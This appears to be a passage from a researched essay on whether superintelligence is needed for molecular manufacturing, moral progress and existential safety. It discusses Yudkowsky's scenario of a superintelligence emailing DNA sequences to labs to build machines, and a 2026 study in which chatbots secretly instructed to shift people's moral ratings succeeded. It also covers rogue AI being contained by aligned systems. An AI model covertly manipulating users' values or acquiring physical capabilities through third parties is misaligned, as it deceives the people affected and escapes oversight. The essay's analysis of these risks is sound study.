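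The other route starts with molecules that assemble themselves. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded long strands of DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, with details about 6 nanometres wide. In 2018 researchers in Munich built a 25-nanometre DNA arm on a 55-nanometre plate and used electric fields to move it into position within milliseconds. The arm moves much faster than a microscope can move molecules, and one test tube can hold billions of copies. But the arm moved cargo and did not build anything by forming strong bonds. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) lists DNA structures, designed proteins and artificial molecular machines among the field's achievements, but still describes the factory as a long-term goal.

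The National Research Council's committee explained that self-assembly has no built-in way to correct errors, so the chance of a faultless product falls as the number of parts grows. Cells solve this by sorting and checking parts along the way, and engineers would have to do something similar.

Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists. Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the bioengineer Adam Marblestone thought the biological route was more promising, while the physicist Philip Moriarty preferred using microscopes. But Jones doubted that soft biological machines could ever build the hard, dry ones Drexler wants.

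### Is design the obstacle?

CBN's work provides evidence on both sides. When the probe pulls away from a molecule, the carbon pair has to break its bond with either the molecule or the silicon surface. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively, a difference of about 1 per cent. By these figures the bond with the surface is slightly weaker, so the carbon should tend to stay on the molecule, but in the laboratory it nearly always stayed on the surface. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement gave the right result, but without the experiment the researchers would have had little reason to trust one calculation over the other.

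The redesigned molecule shows how much good design can achieve. Blue and colleagues reasoned that replacing the original molecule's one germanium atom with carbon would make it bind its carbon pair more tightly and pull silicon out of the surface instead. They made this change, shortened the molecule's legs, and got the result they wanted every time. A better designer would presumably have more ideas like this and test fewer bad ones.

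But design can't replace the equipment. CBN's researchers work in an extreme vacuum, usually at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with probes that they first heat to 1,200°C. Building and maintaining such instruments depends on money as much as intelligence. The US government's 2015 budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but no focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing. Richard Jones thought $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports that one company has raised more than $150 million to make microscopic machines, which are far larger than molecules.

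Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress was slow because scientists couldn't agree on whether the goal was feasible or how to reach it. Richard Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. Both could be partly right. Since only a few groups have tried, the slow progress since 1992 doesn't show that thousands of human researchers would fail if they worked on the problem for a century.

### Could a superintelligence do it in a week?

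Yudkowsky described a much faster version of the biological route in a 2008 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In his scenario, a superintelligence works out how to design proteins for any purpose, emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and gets somebody to mix the products. The proteins form a simple molecular machine that takes instructions and builds better machines. He thought this might take about a week once the AI could design the proteins.

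AI has since become good at predicting protein structures and designing proteins, but no molecular factory has followed. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because these systems were not superintelligent. AlphaFold's training is more revealing, because it relied on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades. Nobody has a comparable collection of measurements for machines that build with strong bonds in a vacuum.

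A superintelligence couldn't calculate everything it didn't know. Quantum mechanics covers ordinary chemistry, but the work of solving its equations exactly, using known general methods on ordinary computers, grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, and a small error can reverse a prediction when two bonds are almost equally strong, as CBN found. Real samples also contain impurities and defects that can't be identified in advance from equations.

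Yudkowsky's best reply would be the one Drexler made about proteins in 1981, that a designer only needs to find enough predictable reactions, not predict every reaction. A superintelligence could avoid reactions whose outcome depends on small differences between bonds and choose ones with a wide margin for error. It could also run thousands of experiments at once and learn more from each. This would be enough only if a complete route exists that uses only predictable steps, and nobody knows whether one does.

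If there is no such route, how long the work takes depends on how many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose human researchers would need 200 successive rounds of three months each, or 50 years. A superintelligence that needed only 20 rounds would take five years. That would be an enormous advantage, but the work would still take much longer than a week, and people would eventually finish it without superintelligence.

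The finished factory's great complexity is also a poor reason to think that people couldn't design it. Engineers already design chips with billions of transistors by using software and repeating simple units, and Drexler's factory would also repeat its parts. AI below superintelligence could help with the chemistry and run the microscopes, as it already does at Oak Ridge. So if atomically precise manufacturing is possible, it probably doesn't require superhuman design. The evidence for this is weaker than for ageing, because nobody has shown that the whole factory can work.

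### Does a good future need it?

Drexler wrote in 1981 that these abilities "may not prove necessary to the achievement of any particular objective". That still seems right for most of the goals people care about. The most promising treatments for ageing use drugs and genes. Freitas's interstellar probes use ordinary machinery, so they could spread through the Milky Way without placing individual atoms. Computers can keep improving for some time by other means.

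A few goals may depend more heavily on building with atomic precision. Reviving a preserved brain might require repairing individual molecules, and tiny probes to other galaxies might be impossible without such precision. Technological maturity would include this ability by definition, as long as physics allows it.

Some societies might choose to do without the technology. Open Philanthropy warns that self-copying factories would let small groups produce weapons cheaply and in large numbers. It also discusses "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the natural world to make more of themselves, though Drexler says this could happen only by design. But he argued in his letters to Smalley that a country that failed to develop the technology while its rivals did would in effect be disarming itself.

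## Does moral progress need superhuman minds?

A society with Drexler's factories could make medicine or weapons, and people who settled other stars could take factory farming with them. How good the future is therefore depends on people's values as well as their technology. Some writers doubt that humans are good enough at ethics to find the right values on their own. If they are correct, humanity could defeat ageing and fill the galaxy without superintelligence and still miss most of its long-term potential.

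### What would count as moral progress?

Moral realists believe there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and to them moral progress means that people's beliefs and behaviour move closer to those facts. Antirealists deny that such facts exist, but they can still call a change progress if it brings people closer to what they would want after learning more and thinking carefully. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025, *Better Futures*) thinks that where realists speak of the correct moral view, antirealists can usually substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

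What a superintelligence could add to moral progress depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, it might discover some that people never would. If there aren't, it could only help people work out what they would want if they reasoned perfectly, and two people who did might still want different things.

On either view, people easily overestimate moral progress because they measure it by their own values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the same series, points out that values have trivially moved towards modern ones, since modern values are the ones we ended up with. Some things have also got worse, such as factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

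### Knowing that slavery was wrong

Nearly everyone today counts the abolition of slavery as progress. Its history helps to distinguish finding out what is right from getting people to act on it.

Humans worked out that slavery is wrong without superhuman intelligence. Enslaved people hardly needed an argument to see it. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned owning human beings in the fourth century. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery that relied mainly on the rule that people should treat others as they want to be treated.

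But Parliament didn't ban the British slave trade until 1807, and Brazil kept slavery until 1888. Many people who accepted the argument did nothing about it. The American politician Patrick Henry admitted in a 1773 letter that he couldn't justify slavery, and that he owned slaves because living without them would be inconvenient.

Petitions, boycotts, money and force also did much to end slavery. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom in a revolution that began in 1791. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Many other countries gave up slavery under British pressure, as Forethought notes. A superintelligence might have helped end slavery sooner, but it wouldn't have needed to discover anything to do so.

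Abolition may have been an unusually easy case, though, because enslaved people could argue, escape and rebel. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't campaign against it. Engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain, however badly their owners treat them. On some views, it is also a loss if happy lives never begin, but people who will never exist can't object. Someone else has to notice mistakes like these, so past progress is weaker evidence that people will correct them.

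### Deferring to a better judge

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that people would be foolish to let their own moral views determine the whole future. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. In sixteenth-century Paris, people burned cats for entertainment, and today's moral beliefs probably contain errors just as serious. Even someone who knew that only pleasure and pain matter would have to decide how to weigh intensity against duration, and whether two identical copies of a happy brain are twice as good as one. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any of these questions could be catastrophic.

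Bostrom therefore proposes a principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics, so people should defer to it "whenever feasible". In an earlier paper, he wrote that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking (Bostrom, 2006). That qualification is important because Patrick Henry's problem wasn't a lack of cognitive ability.

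It would also be hard to tell whether the superintelligence was right. A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but ethics has no similar check. One possible test would be to train an AI only on texts written before 1600 and see whether it condemned slavery. That would be impressive if it did, but it would show only that the AI could anticipate today's views, which may also be wrong.

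Bostrom asked what goals people should give a superintelligence if they build one. His argument is a good reason not to write today's values permanently into such a machine, but it doesn't show that people would stop making moral progress without one.

### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known plan for this kind of deference is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to apply the same reasoning to all of humanity by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together.

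The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should stop safely instead of guessing.

Bostrom likes the plan partly because enemies could all accept it. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist each believe that people who knew more would come to share their views. The plan also leaves room for moral growth, which a fixed list of values would not. But people might agree on very little even after ideal reflection. The AI would then leave most questions for people to settle in the ordinary way.

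Yudkowsky also grades extrapolated wishes by their distance from what a person wants now. At a short distance, the person would agree as soon as someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they couldn't understand it at all. People can cover short and medium distances on their own, given enough time, as the descendants of slave owners did. Only the long distances clearly require a superhuman mind, and Yudkowsky trusts wishes at that distance least. For example, if our far-off future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't follow, he thinks that would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not filling everyone's life with them.

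### A narrow target

Slow human progress may still not be enough if a very good future requires getting almost everything right. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and "mostly great" if it has at least half. They argue that even mostly great futures are a narrow target that people will probably miss unless they deliberately aim for it.

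"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, with no war and hardly any suffering. This society could still lose most of its potential value through a single mistake. For instance, it might stay small when it could have filled many galaxies, or treat vast numbers of digital minds as property. It might also pursue the wrong kind of wellbeing, such as constant bliss if friendship and achievement are what matter.

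This conclusion depends heavily on how the parts of a good future combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of its value as the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a society scores 80 per cent on each, it achieves only 11 per cent of the best possible value. It would need more than 93 per cent on each to be mostly great. If the factors were added instead, the same society would achieve 80 per cent.

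MacAskill and Moorhouse's measure of value is also demanding. On this measure, if a common-sense utopia has less than 60 per cent of the value of the best future, a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than a certainty of the utopia. Many people would find that hard to believe, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's world.

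Even if the target is narrow, superintelligence might not help people hit it. Forethought mostly considers a world that already has superintelligent advisers, and MacAskill still expects the future, if humanity survives, to have only 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have. People might ask for advice only within the limits of their religion or ideology. They might also ignore the advice, just as someone could suspect that a million years of reflection would stop them favouring their partner over strangers, and still buy their partner a birthday present. Moral facts, if they exist, might seem too alien for anyone to act on, and if they don't, people who started from different values would probably reach different conclusions.

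MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A superintelligence might help enforce such a deal, but people could think of and agree to it without one.

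### Taking time to think

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests another way to avoid missing the target. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in the blog post *For A Deep Reflection*, he proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time to work out what it really wants. He calls this the Long Reflection. *Long reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, cites suggested lengths that include tens of thousands of years and, from MacAskill, perhaps a million.

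The same entry reports the objection that, to become safe, humanity would almost certainly have to make irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and human enhancement, which are the kind of decisions that people were supposed to reflect on first. Somebody would also have to stop impatient groups from settling the galaxy in the meantime, and a government strong enough to do that might never give up its power.

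The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, rejects the long reflection altogether. According to one reply in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, this comes from a difference in values, because Hanson doesn't particularly want the far future to be good by present human standards. Anyone who shares his attitude has little reason to want a long reflection, with or without superintelligence.

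*For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI could do more moral thinking in a few years than people could in 1,000, which would make the wait much less dangerous if civilisation were still at risk. But a reader commented under the post that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people keep checking them against the world, in ethics as in anything else. Abolition supports this to some extent. Many British readers changed their minds after reading first-hand accounts such as the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, and faster thinking would not have replaced those accounts. A short reflection by AI might therefore miss things that people would learn only by living in different kinds of societies.

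### Better institutions or better people

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain past moral progress mainly by the conditions people live in. They argue that humans evolved to respond flexibly to outsiders. People who see signs of disease, violence or scarcity tend to become hostile to other groups, while people who feel safe can extend their concern much further. Institutions that keep people healthy, secure and reasonably prosperous therefore make moral progress more likely. Progress can also reverse, for example when propagandists describe a minority as vermin or a source of infection.

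If this is right, people can keep making moral progress by means they already understand. Forethought is less confident, because the causes of past progress may not last. Liberal values may have spread partly because they suit industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. But this worry applies mainly to a world with very advanced AI. If people went without superintelligence and kept doing most of the work, liberal societies would be more likely to keep whatever advantage they have had.

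In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that institutions and education are enough. They argue that human morality evolved in small groups, so people care too little about strangers and future generations, while technology makes it ever easier to cause enormous harm. They want researchers to look for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and more concerned with justice. This moral enhancement is meant to change people's motivation, which was the harder part of abolition.

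The science of moral enhancement is at a very early stage. Some experiments suggested that the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting, but Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2011 that it could also make them favour their own ethnic group. The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong, without which there is little virtue in doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that naturally kind people are no less free than others. That is a good answer when people choose the treatment themselves, but a government able to make its citizens kinder could probably also make them more obedient.

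### AI as a moral adviser

AI could also help people think about ethics while leaving the decisions to them. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) asked 217 university students to discuss whom a driverless car should protect in an accident. Some worked in groups of three, and others in pairs with an AI that posed as a third student. When the AI was supportive, the students made more claims that gave reasons and acknowledged their limits. When it was contrarian, they considered a slightly wider range of values. Their final choices depended mostly on their initial views. The result is promising, but the groups with an AI also had one fewer person, which alone could have changed the discussion.

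Other experiments show that an adviser can easily become a persuader. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral argument.

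| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot avoided moral argument | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the manipulation. But the persuasive chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale unless they were already there, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The sample was small, and the strictness figures came from only 26 people.

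In an experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas. Some joined a video call with six actors posing as participants, four of whom answered before them. Others first heard answers from what they believed was an AI but was really a set of recordings. On many of the dilemmas, these answers went against common moral views. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with an AI that gave a sentence or two of reasons and 1.56 with an AI that gave none. With short, scripted reasons, the supposed AI had nearly as much influence as a unanimous group of people.

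Advice may not always need reasons to influence moral judgments, however. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument.

These experiments show that ordinary chatbots can already change how people reason and what they conclude, but none tested whether AI made anyone's moral views more accurate. An AI adviser therefore doesn't have to be superintelligent to be useful or dangerous. A careful designer might have it raise neglected arguments on several sides and withhold its own verdict, though its choice of arguments would still have some influence.

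### Understanding, and the risk of settling too early

Even perfectly accurate advice might leave people worse at ethics. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who stops eating meat because a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. Eleanor may know that it's wrong without understanding why, so she can't tell whether it's also wrong to wear leather shoes or eat farmed fish. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology, warns that people could lose moral skills if machines make their decisions for them, just as workers lose other skills when machines take over a job.

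How bad it would be to leave moral reasoning to an AI depends on what morality is for. If a superintelligence could end factory farming tomorrow, few people would want it to wait until everyone understood the argument. But people who had lost the habit of moral reasoning would be less likely to notice if the AI's advice was wrong.

The worst outcome would be for a powerful AI to lock in one set of values permanently. If Europeans in 1700 had built a superintelligence to carry out their values, it might have protected slavery forever. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is meant to avoid this by letting the process rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes required it. But a mistake in the original design might also distort the AI's estimate of what people would want to change.

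This gives people a reason to wait, because a society can still defer to a superintelligence later but can't undo a decision to give it irreversible control. Waiting is also risky, because a dictatorship could fix its values for a very long time even without superintelligence. MacAskill therefore thinks the priority should be reaching viatopia, his term for a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and many possible futures are still open. People in such a society could probably keep making moral progress without superhuman minds. They might never discover truths that no human could understand, but they would also have trouble recognising those truths if a superintelligence told them.

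## Can humanity become lastingly safe without superintelligence?

MacAskill's viatopia requires the risk of catastrophe to be very low, and so does every slow route to a good future. People may be able to defeat ageing in 300 years or settle the galaxy in 12 million years, but only if nothing destroys them first. Bostrom thinks superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers. If nothing else could protect humanity, superintelligence would be necessary for survival, even if people could do everything else without it. The alternative is to reach existential security by other means.

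### What slow progress costs

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would have to keep the risk of existential catastrophe below 0.007 per cent per century. The table shows the chance of surviving for various periods if the risk stays constant. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Risk per century | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 40,000 years | Survive 1 million years |
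|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 67% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 96% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.999% | 99.96% | 99% |

If people took ten centuries longer to become safe, they would lose about 10 per cent of their chance of becoming safe at a risk of 1 per cent per century, and about 65 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent per century. The middle column shows roughly how long today's research force would need to make technology ten times as productive.

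In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad collects some estimates of the present danger, which are judgements rather than measurements. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by the same date. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk from natural disasters is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 per cent per century. Nearly all the danger therefore comes from people and what they build.

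About 10 percentage points of Ord's estimate come from AI that doesn't share human goals, according to a report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. If a ban on superintelligence removed all of that risk and changed nothing else, about 7 per cent would remain. At that rate, humanity would have roughly an even chance of lasting another thousand years. So giving up superintelligence might remove the largest single danger without making humanity safe.

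However, constant rates can be misleading. Matthew Rendall notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. That implies less than one chance in 22,000 that humanity lasts 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high, and at a tenth of the rate the chance would be 37 per cent. Someone who found the two rates equally plausible should put the chance at about 18 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

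Rendall adds that some dangers, such as nuclear war, last as long as the weapons do, while others may occur only once, when a new technology arrives. He thinks it is reasonable to put the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. This is his subjective judgement, but it is enough to show that a high risk today doesn't make a long future wildly improbable.

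### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but cannot yet control their inventions. If they survive it, the risk falls. Thorstad models this by assuming a risk *r* of 20 per cent per century for *N* centuries, followed by a much lower risk for ever. Humanity's chance of reaching safety is then (1 − *r*)^*N*.

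He uses the model to work out how much good people would do by cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*:

value = *f* · *v* · [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* · *r* · (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) · *V*

Here *v* is the value of one century of human life and *V* is the value of a future that starts out safe. The first term is the benefit during the perils, which is always less than *v*. The second term is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by *V*. If the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century, humanity can expect 999 more centuries once it is safe.

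The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. The last row adds the chance of reaching safety at all.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| *Chance of reaching safety* | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.001% |

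The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his table and formula both give 16. He compares a short time of perils to a weekend on which someone has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. That person has good reason to do almost anything to survive until Monday. If the danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time they had.

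The same arithmetic shows how much risk would be worth taking to reach safety sooner. Suppose humanity would need ten centuries to become safe without superintelligence, but only two with it. If the other risks came to 7 per cent per century, building superintelligence would improve humanity's chance of reaching safety as long as the attempt had less than about a 44 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they came to only 1 per cent, that limit would fall to about 8 per cent. People who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is may therefore disagree about building it because they disagree about the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison leaves out the option of spending a century or two learning to build it more safely.

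Thorstad doubts that the perilous period will be short and the risk afterwards very low. He criticises three arguments for expecting this, based on wisdom, economic growth and space settlement. But he sets aside the argument that AI will end the perilous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. His objections therefore can't show that superintelligence would fail to make people safe. If they succeed, they help Bostrom's case by weakening the main alternatives.

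### Will people become wise enough?

Sagan thought humanity was at risk because its power was growing faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals stay much the same. Thorstad replies that neither explains why humanity would become wiser or more virtuous, or how this would reduce the risk enough.

Unity is his clearest example. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people joined a world government, the new government would have twenty times as many people to protect as the country's own government did. Even if it reduced the risk twentyfold, from 20 per cent per century to 1 per cent, humanity could still expect to last only about 100 more centuries. The problem with patience is that voters would probably reject a government that cared far more about the distant future than they did.

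These are good reasons not to rely on wisdom alone. But Thorstad probably underestimates unity, because rivalry itself creates danger. Countries that truly united would have no reason to aim nuclear weapons at one another. People also don't need to care about their distant descendants to want protection from extinction, since extinction would kill them too.

### Will people become rich enough?

Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and then falls once the country is rich, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argues that existential risk may follow a similar curve. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and care more about staying alive, so they move workers and scientists from making consumer goods to making the world safer. On this account, risk rises and then falls towards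 zero, even if nobody cares much about the distant future.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth could then be worth some extra danger each year, because people would spend fewer years in danger. Aschenbrenner concludes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety" (quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*). A reader there replies that this conclusion probably fails if the peak in risk is high enough. Aschenbrenner's model also includes a case where people can't avert catastrophe, because risk rises too steeply with the size of the economy and research becomes harder too quickly.

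Thorstad objects that in the model, extinction risk comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Spending on safety can also increase risk. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one now would be a bad idea. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but each country would prefer the others to pay for the world's safety, and politicians have to win the next election. A comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) adds that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are.

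Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer the objection about consumption with a new model, in which technology raises the risk directly:

*δ* = *k* · *A*^*α* · *x*^*β*

Here *δ* is the yearly risk, *A* is the level of technology and *k* is a constant. People consume a share *x* of what they could and give up the rest for safety. The exponent *β* is larger than *α*, so a society that held its consumption steady and spent all its gains on safety would become safer. In this model, humanity can survive in the long run only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this condition fits the evidence. In their example, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. A sudden leap equal to ten years of technological progress would raise that chance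 by 0.7 percentage points.

This doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about politics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if governments handle risk badly enough, faster progress could make catastrophe more likely. They also distinguish the danger of having a technology from the danger of introducing it. Stopping progress would be safest if all the danger came from introducing new technologies. But the world already has nuclear weapons, and a society that stopped progress with some risk remaining would eventually suffer a catastrophe. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

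With the values in the 2024 example, humanity can survive only if technology keeps growing faster than the fifth power of time, which means it must multiply by more than 32 each time the elapsed time doubles. By the growth equation, a constant number of human researchers would multiply it by only about 1.25 over the same period. A society whose research force has stopped growing would therefore get richer too slowly for wealth to make its people safe.

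But Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these values for illustration, and the catastrophe could take a very long time to happen. In their model, technology can also grow forever. If technology has a limit, even a superintelligent civilisation would eventually stop advancing, and the model would predict catastrophe for it too unless mature technology were almost perfectly safe. So the model gives a good reason not to stop advancing while the world is dangerous, but it is weak evidence that only superintelligence can end the danger.

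### Would settling space make people safe?

If people lived on many worlds, an asteroid or a supervolcano could no longer kill everyone. Thorstad replies that these are the smallest dangers. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000 from natural causes and one in 1,000 from climate change. He attributes most of the remaining risk to engineered diseases and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence able to conquer the Earth. Thorstad accepts that settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another, but by the time they existed, humanity would already have faced these perils for millennia.

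Rendall defends settlement in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, arguing that distance slows attacks, which gives defenders time to prepare. Distance also removes many reasons to fight, much as Bolivia and Bhutan have little to quarrel about. Harmful information could still travel at the speed of light, but it would do harm only if someone received it. Some settlers would leave to get away from Earth and might refuse all contact. Even if only a few such settlements survived, humanity could still have a very long future.

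Readers of Rendall's post point out that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so nowhere in the solar system is very remote. They add that settlements on other planets would depend on advanced technology, which would make them easier to destroy than towns on Earth. This dependence also undermines Rendall's suggestion that some settlers might survive by returning to a simple way of life, since nobody could live on Mars with Stone Age tools.

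Settlement would help more in a world without superintelligence, because Thorstad's hardest case would then arise only if somebody broke the ban. A natural epidemic could not easily spread to another star on a voyage of many decades. But people could still carry weapons or dangerous ideas with them, and dangers that all settlements share limit how much safety settlement can provide. Suppose ten settlements each had an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction per century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in ten billion. If there were also a 0.1 per cent chance of something that destroyed them all, it would account for almost all the risk of losing every settlement, and building more settlements wouldn't reduce that risk.

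So settlement can't shorten the time of perils much, but it could make a civilisation that had already survived a thousand years much harder to destroy.

### Shulman's seven reasons

*The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that risk will never fall close to zero because old threats remain, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technologies get cheaper. The post estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years on average. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman gives seven reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The table sorts his reasons by whether they seem to need advanced AI.

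| Shulman's reason | Does it need advanced AI? |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | No |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats | No |
| Countries outside a nuclear war can survive the nuclear winter | No |
| Cheap local production lets industry regrow after a disaster | Probably not, though AI would help |
| Settlements in space protect people from local disasters | No, but settlement would be slow |
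| Aligned AI, meaning AI with the right goals, blocks misaligned AI | Yes |
| AI police enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years | Yes, though perhaps not superintelligence |

A society without superintelligence could have most of what is on the list. But the first five items mainly help people survive disasters, while AI police would stop people from causing them. This difference matters because someone who wants to kill everyone, unlike an asteroid, can look for a way around a barrier.

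One reader doubted that aligned AI could hold off misaligned AI almost every time, and thought this danger alone might add a risk of 1 to 5 per cent per century. Shulman answered that a rogue AI would arrive too late to grow explosively, because aligned systems would already control the resources and vastly outnumber it. He put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, which would give humanity a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A society that successfully banned superintelligence wouldn't need aligned AI to fight misaligned AI, but it would need an equally dependable way to enforce the ban.

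### Cheap ways to destroy the world

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is the best reason to think barriers and wealth won't be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been beneficial and some have been mixed, but one could be a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it, unless people can prevent its use far better than they can today.

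Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. He doesn't know of one, but he worries about engineered viruses and about mirror bacteria, which might escape immune defences because their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. He also shows that some people would want to use a recipe for ruin. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and killed dozens of people with chemical weapons.

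Cheap means of destroying the world are dangerous because more people can get them. Suppose each person who has them has a one in ten million chance per year of trying and succeeding. If 10,000 people have them, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent a century. If a million people have them, the risk is about 10 per cent a year, and humanity will probably be gone within a decade. No ordinary police force could keep the risk low with that many people to watch.

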